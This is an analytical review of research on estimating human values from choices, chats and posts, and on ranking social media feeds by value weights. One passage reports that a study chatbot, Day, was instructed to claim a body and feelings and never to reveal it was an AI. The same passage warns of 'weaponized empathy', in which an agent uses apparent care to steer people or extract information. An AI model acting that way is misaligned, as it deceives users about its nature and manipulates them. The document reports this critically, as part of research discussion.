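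Everyone starts with the same matrix, which leaves little room for their rankings to differ. Liscio and colleagues note that cost-effectiveness always comes first, alone or tied, however a person divides the points. They do not discuss the matrix's other restrictions. Every option with a one for leadership also has a one for cooperation, so leadership can never rank above cooperation. For the same reason, self-determination can never rank above nature. Apart from ties, the matrix fixes the order of six of the ten pairs of values before anyone assigns points.

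The two most popular options have no effect on the ranking. All five values have a one for both "the municipality takes the lead" and "residents do it themselves", so a point for either option raises every score equally. A person who gives all 100 points to the municipality and a person who gives all 100 to the residents both get a five-way tie. Leadership would presumably matter more to the first person and self-determination to the second, and the labels support this. Leadership has 349 labels for the municipality option and 40 for the residents option, while self-determination has 35 and 305. The threshold of 20 turns all four numbers into ones. With a threshold of 50, leadership would count only for the municipality option and self-determination only for the residents option.

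Small changes to the matrix can also affect the result. In the conference paper, Siebert and colleagues set the entry for cooperation under large-scale generation to one, although cooperation has only 17 labels there. With that entry, cooperation would score 100 for the participant above and tie with cost-effectiveness for first place.

### Five methods and their combination

Liscio and colleagues compared five ways of estimating a ranking.

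| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Choices only | Ranks the values by their scores in U |
| Reasons only | Ranks the values by how often the person's motivations mention them |
| Tie-breaking | Takes an existing ranking and, where two values tie, puts a value the person mentions above one they never mention |
| Correction within an option | Looks for a motivation that mentions a value ranked below an unmentioned one, removes the unmentioned value from that option in the person's matrix, and recalculates the scores |
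| Correction between options | Looks for two motivations that imply opposite orders for two values, removes each value from the option where the person did not mention it, and recalculates the scores |

The combined method applies the correction between options, then the correction within options, and finally tie-breaking.

The simplest way to use both choices and motivations is to rank values by choices and use motivations to break ties. If someone gives the options 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points, leadership and cooperation both score 80. If one of this person's motivations mentions cooperation and none mentions leadership, cooperation moves ahead and the rest of the ranking stays the same.

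The two corrections go further by letting a person's reasons overrule the order that the choices suggest. Siebert and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that "valuing is deliberatively consequential", meaning that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. In their example, Alice values online privacy. She may still share a photo of her conference presentation, because in that case she puts social recognition first. But when her friends discuss careless use of social media, one would expect her to bring up privacy. If she never treats privacy as relevant, she probably doesn't value it.

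The corrections need a stronger assumption, that a value someone mentions outranks one they leave out. But a person who writes a single sentence may leave out whatever seems obvious, such as that the municipality shouldn't waste money. People may also give reasons that rationalise a choice they made by intuition. If Scheffler is right, we should expect Alice to mention privacy at some point, but not in every short answer.

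### A worked case

Suppose the participant who gave 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points wrote only one motivation, for the market option, saying just that companies and residents should work together. Annotators label this as cooperation. Cost-effectiveness ranks above cooperation, but the participant didn't mention it. The correction within an option therefore changes the entry for cost-effectiveness and the market in the participant's matrix from one to zero, on the assumption that cost-effectiveness was not a reason for choosing the market. Cost-effectiveness then loses the 30 points the participant gave to that option.

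| Value | Score from choices | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 80 | 80 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Cooperation now leads, and cost-effectiveness and nature are tied. Tie-breaking can't separate them, since the participant mentioned neither.

Leadership keeps its 30 points from the market option, although the participant didn't mention it either, because the correction takes points only from values that rank above the one mentioned. Suppose the participant also explains the 20 points for large-scale generation and mentions only the landscape. Cost-effectiveness then loses those 20 points and falls to 50, below leadership. The participant wrote nothing about either value, so the reasons don't support ranking leadership higher.

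Neither correction changes a zero into a one. If someone gives points to storage and mentions cooperation as the reason, the values ranked above cooperation lose those points, but cooperation doesn't gain them. On average, the combined method reduced the number of ones in a participant's matrix from 21 to 15.7. Liscio and colleagues warn that this could become a problem if the matrix were sparser or if a system applied the method over several consultations.

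The published text and pseudocode for the correction within an option are also inconsistent. In the text, the correction removes a higher-ranked value only if the person did not mention that value. The pseudocode has no such condition, so it would still remove cost-effectiveness and put cooperation first even if the participant had mentioned both as reasons for choosing the market.

### Why the order of the corrections matters

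An invented participant gives 60 points to the municipality option, mentioning only leadership, and 40 to the residents option, mentioning only self-determination. The first reason suggests that the participant ranks leadership above self-determination, and the second suggests the opposite. The table shows how each method handles this conflict.

| Method | Estimated ranking |
|---|---|
| Choices only | All five values tied |
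| Reasons only | Leadership and self-determination tied, then the other three tied |
| Tie-breaking | Same as reasons only |
| Correction within an option | All five values tied |
| Correction between options | Cost-effectiveness, nature and cooperation tied (100), then leadership (60), then self-determination (40) |
| Combined | Leadership (60), then self-determination (40), then the other three tied (0) |

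On its own, the correction between options puts the two values the participant mentioned at the bottom of the ranking. It takes 40 points from leadership and 60 from self-determination, but leaves the other three values unchanged because they are not part of the contradiction. In the combined method, the correction within an option then removes those three values from both options because they rank above the mentioned ones even though the participant did not mention them.

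Liscio and colleagues tried the two corrections in both orders and got consistently better results when they applied the one between options first. This case suggests why. If the correction within an option came first, there would be only ties, so it would change nothing. The correction between options would then leave leadership and self-determination in the last two places.

Choices can also break ties in a ranking based on reasons. In this case, counting the mentions gives a tie between leadership and self-determination, but the combined method uses the points to put leadership first. Such ties are probably common in the reasons-only rankings, because the 876 participants who wrote motivations averaged only about 2.4 labels each across the five values.

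### Comparison with two evaluators

To test the methods, Liscio and colleagues asked two people who knew about values and about this consultation to judge what participants valued. The evaluators saw each participant's points and motivations but not the estimated rankings, and they were not told how the methods worked. For up to four pairs of values per participant, they said which value the participant ranked higher, that the two were equal, or that they did not know. The researchers drew the pairs at random from rankings on which the methods differed.

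The evaluators made 1,047 judgements, of which 766 were usable and 281 were "don't know" answers. The usable judgements included 269 comparisons that both evaluators had made, and they agreed on only 122 (45%). The kappa was 0.247, which counts as fair agreement. Liscio and colleagues report how often each method matched the evaluators.

| Method | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | The 122 judgements on which both agreed |
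|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 23.0% | 29.4% | 27.0% |
| Reasons only | 60.0% | 50.5% | 68.9% |
| Tie-breaking | 38.7% | 36.9% | 44.3% |
| Correction within an option | 55.0% | 44.9% | 59.8% |
| Correction between options | 21.3% | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Combined | 63.0% | 50.9% | 71.3% |

On the agreed judgements, the combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as the method using choices alone. The ratio was 3.31 in the conference paper, which used the same judgements but the matrix with the extra one.

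The ratio is so high mainly because choices alone did so badly. They matched 27% of the judgements, while random guessing among the three possible answers would match about 33%. The matrix is probably a large part of the problem. An evaluator who sees that someone gave most of their points to "residents do it themselves" can reasonably infer that this person cares about self-determination. The choices-only method can't, because a point for that option counts equally for all five values. Choices were a poor guide to values with this matrix, but they might be more informative with a better one.

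There is also little evidence that combining choices with reasons works better than using reasons alone. The combined method matched 87 of the 122 agreed judgements, and reasons alone matched 84. Even under the assumptions most favourable to the combined method, a difference of three could easily arise by chance. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that the two results are similar and call for experiments with other data. There is stronger evidence that using reasons worked much better than using choices in the way this study did.

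Two methods with similar scores can still lead to different advice. Averaged over participants, the reasons-only rankings put leadership first, while the combined rankings put cost-effectiveness and nature at the top and leadership among the last three. Kaptein suggests that a municipality might treat strong support for leadership as a mandate to take charge. Súdwest-Fryslân would find much less support for such a mandate with the combined method than with reasons alone, and the evaluators' judgements hardly help it decide which method to trust.

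### What a match with outside evaluators can show

The evaluators saw only the points and motivations that the methods also used, so they didn't know what the participants actually valued. A high match therefore shows that a program draws roughly the same conclusions as an informed reader. That could be enough for some purposes, such as helping an official who has no time to read thousands of motivations. But the program and the reader can make the same mistake. If a participant cares most about cost but finds it too obvious to mention, both will probably rank cost too low.

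The percentages also depend on which judgements the researchers included. The pairs came from rankings on which the methods differed, so 71.3% is not an estimate of how often the combined method would match people on all pairs of values. The 122 judgements on which the evaluators agreed are also probably the clearer cases. The combined method scored only 63% and 51% on all of each evaluator's judgements. Both scores are still higher than the evaluators' rate of agreement with each other, which was 45% on shared comparisons, although the scores come from a larger set of comparisons.

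The two evaluators may have agreed so little because one chose "equal" more readily, or because they often put the two values in opposite orders, which would be more serious. Liscio and colleagues do not report how many disagreements were of each kind. The evaluators may also have read the same text differently, since the students who labelled motivations from this consultation for Dobrinoiu and colleagues also disagreed widely. With only two evaluators, it is hard to know how much the results would change with two others.

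In value inference, Liscio and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a process works as intended, from validation, which checks whether it satisfies the people who use it. Agreement with outside evaluators can contribute to verification, but validation requires asking the participants. Liscio and colleagues say that consulting participants would be the most effective way to address the limits of outside judgements. Siebert and colleagues imagine an AI agent that tells a user that privacy seems to matter more to them than social recognition, and asks whether that is correct. Such a question is more concrete than a general questionnaire about values, especially if the agent also shows the choices and reasons behind its estimate. Nobody asked the participants in Súdwest-Fryslân such questions, because the consultation was already over.

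### Choosing whom to question

A participant's choices and reasons may appear to conflict because the system made a mistake, such as mislabeling a motivation. Or the participant may really have chosen one thing and argued for another, perhaps because they disagree with how the matrix links options to values, or because they don't always act on their values. Asking the participant about the conflict could correct the label, or prompt them to reconsider their choice or explain it better.

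Asking everyone would take a lot of effort and might put people off taking part. Liscio and colleagues therefore proposed questioning the participants with the greatest conflict first. They expected the largest conflicts to reveal the largest mistakes, so correcting those mistakes would quickly improve the language model that labels everyone's motivations.

They measured the conflict with the Kemeny distance between a person's choices-only ranking and their reasons-only ranking:

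d = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼₖ − yⱼₖ|

For the choices-only ranking, xⱼₖ is 1 if value j ranks above value k, −1 if it ranks below, and 0 if they tie. The same rule gives yⱼₖ for the reasons-only ranking. A pair of values adds 2 to the distance if the two rankings order them oppositely, 1 if only one ranking ties them, and 0 if the rankings agree. With five values there are ten pairs, so the distance ranges from 0 to 20.

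For the participant in the worked case who mentioned only cooperation, the choices rank cost-effectiveness above cooperation and the reasons rank them the other way round, which adds 2 to the distance. Both rankings put cooperation above the other three values, which adds nothing. The remaining six pairs are ordered in the choices-only ranking but tied in the reasons-only ranking, because the participant mentioned none of those values, and they add 1 each. The total distance is 8, and three quarters of it comes from what the participant left unsaid rather than from a contradiction. Liscio and colleagues also found an average distance of 8 in the real data.

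Suppose another participant gives the same points but writes only "seems best to me". The reasons-only ranking is a five-way tie, and the distance is 10. The strategy would select this person for questioning before the one who contradicted their own choices, although the model could learn at most that this sentence expresses none of the five values.

### The test of the strategy

Liscio and colleagues tested the strategy in a simulation, using the four annotators' labels in place of participants' answers. They trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model similar to BERT, to label the motivations, starting with the labelled motivations of 10% of the available participants. In each of five rounds, the strategy chose another 39 participants (5%), and the researchers added those participants' labelled motivations to the training data. After each round, they measured how well the model labelled the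 motivations of participants set aside for testing, and how far those participants' estimated rankings were from the best rankings the model could produce with all the data.

They compared the strategy with two others. One chose 39 participants at random in each round. The other, uncertainty sampling, chose the 145 motivations whose labels the model predicted with the least confidence, regardless of who wrote them.

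The three strategies did not differ significantly. With each, the model improved quickly and came close to its best result after training on about 30% of the motivations. At about 15% of the data, uncertainty sampling produced slightly worse rankings than the other two strategies, but the differences were too small to support a conclusion.

Liscio and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the accuracy of the rankings depends most on the accuracy of the labels, and in such a small dataset all three strategies improved the labels at about the same rate. Second, they suspect that a large distance is a poor sign that a participant's motivations will be useful for training the model. Short or missing reasons create ties and therefore large distances, so their strategy tended to choose people who had written fewer motivations than average. As a result, it collected fewer labelled motivations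 per round than random selection.

The simulation also left out some likely benefits of asking people questions. The researchers measured the rankings of participants whom the strategy had not questioned, so the results show only how much some people's answers help with estimating the values of others. In a real consultation, an answer would also directly correct the estimate for the person who gave it. And since the participants couldn't respond, the simulation couldn't test whether a question would lead people to change their choices or give better reasons.

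Even without questions, mistakes in the labels may not distort the rankings much. When trained on all the data, RobBERT had an F1 of 0.64 for the five values. Kaptein's earlier, simpler method, based on word vectors, reached about 0.3 for all 18 values and 0.55 for the six most common. Liscio and colleagues also compared the combined rankings based on RobBERT's labels with those based on the annotators' labels, and found an average distance of 1.88, slightly less than one reversed pair. But the model labelled the same motivations it had been trained on, so the distance would probably be larger in a new consultation.

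Liscio and colleagues suggest that a future strategy could look for people with many ties in their estimated rankings or with unusual choices. They also warn that selecting the largest inconsistencies can fill the training data with atypical or careless answers. The distance could also count only the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The participant who mentioned cooperation would then have a distance of 2 and the one who wrote "seems best to me" a distance of 0, so the system would first question the person whose choices and reasons conflict.

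## Estimating values from chats and posts

In the Dutch energy consultation, participants divided points among options and gave reasons. Most online writing doesn't come with a choice like this. To estimate values from posts or chats alone, researchers build a value profile, which gives a person a score for each value on a list. They divide the person's writing into pieces, label each piece with the values it expresses, and combine the labels into scores, which they sort to rank the values. The main difficulty is that a person who never mentions a value may not care about it, or may just not have had a reason to bring it up.

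### Counting mentions on Reddit

In an early large study, *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, van der Meer, Vossen and colleagues (2023) built value profiles of about 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments to test whether people with different values disagree more. They used an existing dataset of paired posts from forums on Brexit, climate, Black Lives Matter and the two main US parties. Crowd workers had labelled whether each reply agreed with the post above it. For each user who was still active, they collected up to 1,000 recent posts and removed those from entertainment forums and other places where values seemed unlikely to come up.

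A BERT classifier then judged whether each post was related to each of Schwartz's ten values. A user's score for a value was its share of all the value mentions in that user's posts. For example, a user with 40 mentions of security out of 100 value mentions would score 0.4 for security. Both this score and the ranking of values by how often a participant's motivations mention them rest on the assumption that people talk more about what they value more.

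The profiles don't show whether a user supports or opposes a value, which is a serious limitation in a study of disagreement. One of the two datasets used to train the classifier distinguished acting on a value from acting against it, but the researchers merged those two labels into a single label indicating that the value was relevant.

Van der Meer and colleagues ran 100 tests, combining the five forums with four measures of similarity and five minimum numbers of value mentions per user. For each test they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses explain the data. A factor above 1 meant the data favoured the hypothesis that people who disagree have less similar profiles. Most tests favoured no difference. Six had a Bayes factor above 3, a common threshold for positive evidence, and five of these came from the Black Lives Matter forum, where users' profiles varied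 most. But those five tests analysed largely the same people with different settings, so they are closer to one finding than to five. The sixth came from the Brexit forum and used few profiles.

In a second experiment, 26 people filled in a 21-item values questionnaire and said whether they agreed with Reddit posts. The researchers compared their questionnaire profiles with the estimated profiles of the people who wrote the posts. Most of these results favoured neither hypothesis, so it remains unclear whether poor estimates had hidden a real link. When the researchers read individual cases, they found that some profiles contained too little information, because the users had written little about values or the classifier had missed what they had written. In other cases, the users disagreed about facts rather than values.

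*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) studied a Reddit forum where users mark the replies that changed their minds. Persuasion was associated with users having compatible value priorities before the exchange and with their values becoming more aligned during it.

### Weighing each conversation

*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) presents a more careful way of combining labels. The system of the same name reads a person's existing chats from services such as WhatsApp and Discord and builds a separate profile for each chat partner or group.

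The system starts a new conversation whenever more than two hours pass between messages. Changing this gap to anything from half an hour to 12 hours made little difference when the researchers tested it on three chat logs. The resulting profiles had an average correlation of at least 0.989 with those from the two-hour gap.

The language model Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) then rates each of Schwartz's ten values in each conversation. A rating of 5 means the person strongly expresses the value, and 1 means they reject it or act against it. If the conversation has no evidence either way, the model enters −1, and the system leaves that rating out. The model also gives two scores from 0 to 100, one for how much the conversation reveals about the person's values in general ("insightfulness") and one for how strong the evidence is for each value. Together these set the weight of a rating:

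weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insightfulness / 100) × evidence / 100

A highly revealing conversation can count five times as much as one that reveals nothing. The researchers chose this ratio because people in a pilot found that it made the profiles better match their own view of each relationship.

Suppose a person has three conversations with their boss, and the system is estimating self-direction.

| Conversation | Rating | Insightfulness | Evidence | Weight |
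|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing a new project | 5 | 80 | 90 | 0.756 |
| Rescheduling a meeting | 2 | 10 | 40 | 0.112 |
| Birthday wishes | No evidence | – | – | – |

The weighted average is (0.756 × 5 + 0.112 × 2) / 0.868, or about 4.6, compared with 3.5 for a plain average. If the model had mistakenly rated the birthday wishes 1 and given them the same two scores as the meeting, the weighted average would drop to 4.2.

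Gemma made this kind of mistake often. In early tests, 38% of its ratings were 1s, compared with 3.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the same conversations. In about 70% of the cases that Gemma rated 1, GPT-5.2 found no evidence. Koo and colleagues rewrote the prompt to explain the difference, which reduced the share of 1s to 20%. They also added the evidence score to limit the effect of the remaining mistakes.

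Even in the main study, Gemma rated self-direction, stimulation and conformity in over 94% of conversations, though it seems unlikely that so many text message exchanges contain evidence about conformity. It rated tradition in only 18% of conversations and universalism in 21%, so the scores for those values depend on much less text.

### One person, several profiles

Eighteen people, mostly students, gave the system 79 chat logs containing 5,869 conversations. To test whether the profiles differed between relationships, Koo and colleagues built each profile from 70% of the conversations and had a program match other conversations to the closest profile. The program picked the right relationship 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance, and did better than chance for 16 of the 18 people.

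Participants also answered up to ten questions each before they saw any results, such as whether they showed more achievement towards one contact than another. Their non-neutral answers matched the system's on the direction of the difference in 71.2% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The researchers asked only about the largest differences the system had found for each person, so agreement on smaller ones is probably lower.

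Some differences came from people's roles. One participant's profile showed more power and less benevolence in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. Another participant was surprised by her high self-direction in chats with her boss, until she reread them and noticed how much freedom he gave her.

Other differences came from the subject of the chat. One participant scored high on achievement in a group about speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible), and he attributed the score to what the group talked about. The matching test can't show whether such a difference comes from the subject or from the participant's values, because a program could recognise the speedrunning group from its constant talk of records even if he cared no more about achievement there than elsewhere. A stricter test would compare conversations on the same subject with different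 people.

Koo and colleagues describe these profiles as "demonstrated values", meaning the values a person expresses in one relationship, and not as estimates of what that person values in general. They regard no profile as more authentic than another. Participants also distinguished between expressed and general values, and one said he valued achievement far more than his chats showed. An AI system needs to make this distinction too, because an assistant that reads only someone's work messages would mostly see the values the job calls for and could go wrong when helping with a family decision.

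Chats also leave out a lot. One participant called his father for anything important, and another used Discord mainly for voice chat, so more text from the same chats wouldn't fill these gaps. The model took some jokes literally, too. It gave one man a low universalism score in his chats with his mother because of a joke, and the threatening religious language in another's chat was a running joke about *The Exorcist*.

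### A month with a chatbot

A system could also get people to open up by chatting with them. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties, with 15 cultural identities between them, chatted with a bot called Day for about a month and sent it an average of 159 messages each. Day ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to behave like a curious friend.

Yun and colleagues say that Day's prompt didn't mention extracting values, so that values would emerge naturally. But before each session, another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the earlier chats and wrote a strategy that was added to Day's prompt. In one of the two versions of its instructions, Gemini was asked about the person's "core motivations, fears, values". Some of the conversations may therefore have focused on values more than ordinary small talk does.

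In two-hour interviews afterwards, participants judged how the AI had interpreted their chats. They first explored a map of the topics they had discussed, grouped under headings such as work and people, with the AI's interpretation of how they felt about each. They rated the map 3.95 out of 5 for representing their values accurately. Several noticed that it overrepresented topics they happened to have discussed, such as their job.

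Next, the AI answered five questions in each participant's name. One was about wealth and one was about community versus individual freedom. Participants had written the other three themselves, as questions they would ask a potential friend. They rated four unlabelled answers to each question from "not like me at all" (0% in the table) to "very much like me" (100%).

| What the answer was based on | Wealth | Community or freedom | Own questions | Overall |
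|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 76% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| The person's questionnaire | 77% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Random values | 51% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| The opposite of the person | 37% | 42% | 25% | 35% |

Answers based on random values still scored 51%, since an agreeable, general answer sounds a little like almost anyone. Answers based on chats scored clearly higher, but only slightly higher than answers based on 19 numbers from a questionnaire. This small advantage may come from style, because the chats gave the model a person's phrasing and personal details, such as one participant's fear of heights, and the rating didn't separate how an answer sounded from the position it took. One participant, an extrovert, had asked about personality type. The AI answered as an introvert, but she still rated the answer "very much like me" and thought the mistake was fair because Day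 knew her only from the chat.

### Comparing the predictions with questionnaires

The third part of the interview allows a more direct check. Participants had filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which has three items for each of his 19 narrower values. Each item describes a person, such as one who finds it important to be wealthy, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person from 1 to 6. Gemini answered the same items on each participant's behalf, using only their chats.

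The model gave exactly the same answer as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two people answering at random would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. Always guessing 5 might do better than chance, but Yun and colleagues don't report that comparison. When they combined the items into scores for the 19 values, the model's scores had a moderate rank correlation of about 0.58 with the participants' scores.

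Accuracy varied a lot between values. The last column below shows weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered scales that penalises large errors more than small ones.

| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Societal security | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face (public image) | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction in thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |

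The model's estimates for self-direction in thought were usually within a point, probably because most of these participants rated independent thinking highly. But the estimates barely distinguished those who valued it more from those who valued it less. The figures for single values are also uncertain because there were only 20 participants. Research on personality has larger samples. For example, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) paired 555 interviews with questionnaire scores.

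The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect a bias from its training data, which would fit the earlier finding that language models label too many texts as openness to change. Gaps in the chats could also explain the pattern. Only 6% of the topics the system extracted were about culture, and Gemini had to rate every item from 1 to 6, with no option to say that it had no evidence. If it gave low scores to whatever people hadn't mentioned, it would underestimate tradition most. Casual talk about daily life is also full of small decisions that can look like self-direction. Running the same chats again with a "no evidence" option would show how much of the bias comes from missing evidence.

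Individual answers show both kinds of error. One participant rated the importance of being wealthy 5, but the model gave it 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. Another rated caring for nature 6, but the model gave it 2, and he was surprised that it hadn't connected his talk of meditation with nature. A third rated never being shamed 3, because she doesn't much care what others think of her. The model gave it 6 because she had told Day that she exists as if embarrassed to exist.

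Participants also compared a chart of their questionnaire scores with a chart of the model's estimates, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the questionnaire chart. The other five may have been right to prefer the model's, since one had misread some of the questions and another thought her habit of choosing middle answers had flattened her results.

### When the explanation is more convincing than the profile

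After the blind comparison, participants could read the model's reasons for all 57 answers. It wrote them as the participant, in the first person, and sometimes in the participant's own language. One man had given the security and stability of his country a rating of 5. The subject had never come up in the chats, but the model rated it 2 and explained that this was "not really something I think about". The man accepted the explanation: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

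When a participant agrees with the model's rating after reading its reasons, his agreement doesn't show whether he learned something about himself or a fluent sentence talked him out of a value he holds. Both seem to have happened in the study. A woman who had rated caring for nature 5 thought the model's rating of 2 was fair, because she cared about nature but did little for it. Someone else realised after reading the reasons that he had misunderstood some of the questions.

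At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values, but only seven agreed that AI systems can have them. The 13 had just spent two hours with personalised and often impressive material, including the explanations, and there was no comparison group that went without it. Yun and colleagues distinguish perceived from actual alignment and treat participants' judgements as evidence only of perceived alignment. The questionnaire comparison is better evidence of accuracy, and the blind choice between charts is useful because participants made it before reading any reasons.

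*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) found a similar gap in measuring personality. Scores that a language model drew from conversations correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.38 to 0.58, but participants rated the two methods as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5.

Researchers could measure the effect of explanations by giving some people a profile with deliberate errors and equally fluent reasons, then counting how many errors they accept. Yun and colleagues didn't try this, but they recommend explanations that are easier to resist. These would include reasons for and against an estimate, its uncertainty and quotes from the messages behind it. Value Faces already links each profile to its conversations. One participant used those links to reject the claim that he had finished a task out of concern for his group, saying he "just wanted to get things done".

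### Consent, and the people who never joined

Someone who complains about work to a chatbot may not realize they are revealing their values, unlike someone who answers a values questionnaire. In the study with Day, 70% of participants said they weren't uneasy about seeing an AI analyse their chats, but 85% worried about companies building value profiles. One participant said that Day had seemed like a person but had been "taking notes" in the background.

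Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which an agent seems caring and understanding but uses that impression to steer people or draw information out of them. A value profile would help such an agent choose its arguments. Day shows how little it takes to make an agent seem friendly. Its prompt told it to claim a body and feelings and never to identify itself as an AI, and participants talked to it for far longer than the study required.

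Consent from the user doesn't cover everyone in the chats. One participant discussed her mother's politics with Day and another talked about his roommate's habits, which gave the system material for profiles of people who had never agreed to take part. Value Faces also sends chat partners' messages to its model, under generic labels, to give it context. Koo and colleagues obtained consent from everyone in the chats they used to compare models, but don't mention doing so for the 79 logs in the main study. The Reddit users had posted in public, but not to have their values profiled.

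Technical measures reduce the exposure of private data. Value Faces removes names before the model reads the messages, runs the model on university-managed servers and deletes the messages after labelling. To protect privacy, nobody checked the labels by hand, so their accuracy was not tested directly. Letting people choose which chats to share also affects the profile. In pilot sessions, several people held back chats they considered too sensitive, and Koo and colleagues think those chats may come from the relationships in which people express their values most strongly.

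Yun and colleagues want systems to show when they infer values, limit how much they infer, and let people revoke those inferences, including inferences about others. Van der Meer and colleagues say people must be able to influence how a system builds their profile, and want a person to verify automated results before they affect anyone. A system can also avoid inferring values from private conversations. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) takes the profile from a questionnaire and selects the values that matter for each request. This takes the user some time at the start, but they know which answers the system is using, and it doesn't involve anyone else's messages.

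## Turning value weights into decisions

AI systems usually turn an estimate of a person's values into a decision by giving each value a weight, which sets how strongly it should count, and then picking the options that score best. The most thorough tests of this approach involve ranking social media posts.

Platforms order posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and shares. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-ordered people's own feeds on X (formerly Twitter) by values instead. They used Schwartz's 19 values rather than a list drawn from a collection of opinions, so their experiments test the decision step on its own.

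### Scoring and sorting posts

GPT-4o reads each post, including its images and links, and scores it from 0 to 6 on each value. These scores were closer to readers' average ratings than an individual reader's were. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show less of it) to 1 (show more). The system multiplies each value score by its weight and adds up the results:

total = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

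Here v₁ to v₁₉ are the post's value scores and w₁ to w₁₉ are the user's weights. Posts with the highest totals go to the top of the feed, and tied posts keep the platform's order.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues illustrate this with two users, Jeanne and Jeff. Suppose Jeanne gives a weight of 1 to caring, dependability and concern for all people, and −1 to achievement, dominance and resources, which lie on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle. Jeff reverses these weights, and both leave the other values at 0. The posts and scores below are invented.

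| Post | Value scores | Total for Jeanne | Total for Jeff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks neighbours who cooked for a sick family | Caring 6, dependability 3 | 9 | −9 |
| Announces a promotion and a pay rise | Achievement 5, resources 3 | −8 | 8 |
| Celebrates a runner who raised a record sum for a hospital | Caring 4, achievement 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives tomorrow's weather | None | 0 | 0 |

Jeanne sees the grateful family first and the promotion last, while Jeff sees them the other way round. For both, the runner ties with the weather forecast because the points for caring and achievement cancel out. If Jeanne decides she wants to hear about her colleagues' successes and raises her weight for achievement to 0.5, the runner's total rises from 0 to 6 and the promotion's from −8 to −0.5.

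The scores also don't distinguish posts that have nothing to do with a value from posts that go against it, because GPT-4o gives both a 0. A post that mocks people for helping strangers would score 0 for caring, so Jeanne's weight for caring would not move it below the weather forecast.

### Whether people recognise the result

In the first experiment, 141 US users of X filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. In each of four trials, they then compared two unlabelled feeds side by side. One feed kept the platform's order. The system ranked the other by giving a weight of 1 to one of the participant's top values and 0 to all the others. Each feed showed the top 20 of roughly 270 posts from the participant's own account. Participants were given the value's name and definition, and chose which feed contained more content reflecting it.

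Participants chose the right feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed at random whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised the feed in about 52% of trials. The results varied a lot between values.

| Value | Participants who saw this feed | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity to rules | 16 | 93.8% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% |
| Concern for all people | 55 | 89.1% |
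| Achievement | 30 | 86.7% |
| Societal security | 45 | 75.6% |
| Self-direction in thought | 84 | 72.6% |
| Hedonism | 39 | 69.2% |
| Self-direction in action | 71 | 62.0% |
| Interpersonal conformity | 17 | 47.1% |

Participants held the two kinds of self-direction strongly more often than any other value, and they had more trouble recognising them than most others. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that laypeople find some values harder to understand. They also point out that the platform's own ranking may already favour values like novelty and independence, which would make the two feeds more alike. In their second experiment, hedonism and stimulation were indeed the strongest values in the platform's feeds.

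In that experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Everyone saw all 19 sliders but could move at most one, two, three, four, five or all of them, depending on their group. They watched their feed change as they adjusted the sliders. Then, in four trials with new posts, they tried to pick out the feed that used their weights.

People who moved one slider chose correctly 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more. After the same correction for guessing as before, recognition fell from about 45% of trials to 23%. Moving still more sliders did not significantly reduce it further. The researchers decided to compare one slider with several only after seeing the data, so this result is less certain than those they planned to test.

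They attribute the drop to mental effort, since participants had to keep several values in mind. But a feed that mixes five values may instead express each one less clearly. One could test this by measuring whether the top 20 posts express the chosen values less strongly as the number of sliders grows. If they don't, the difficulty lies with the reader.

### Why recognition is a weak test

Neither experiment measured whether people preferred the value-ranked feed or were better off with it. Testing for recognition favours exaggerated feeds, since 20 posts about caring are easier to identify than a mixture of caring, news and jokes that the same person might enjoy more. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues treat recognition as a necessary condition. If people can't see any connection between their weights and the feed, the ranking probably doesn't reflect their preferences.

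People's values in life are also only loosely related to what they want to read. Someone who cares a lot about personal security, for example, may not want to read about burglaries every morning. Among the 47 participants who could move all the sliders, the average correlation between the weights they set and their questionnaire scores was 0.39. Even if a value profile were perfectly accurate, a system that took its weights directly from it would often build a different feed from the one the person would choose.

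The order of these participants' feeds barely correlated with the platform's order (0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But a random order would also have a correlation near zero, so the low correlation shows that the feeds changed a lot but not whether they improved.

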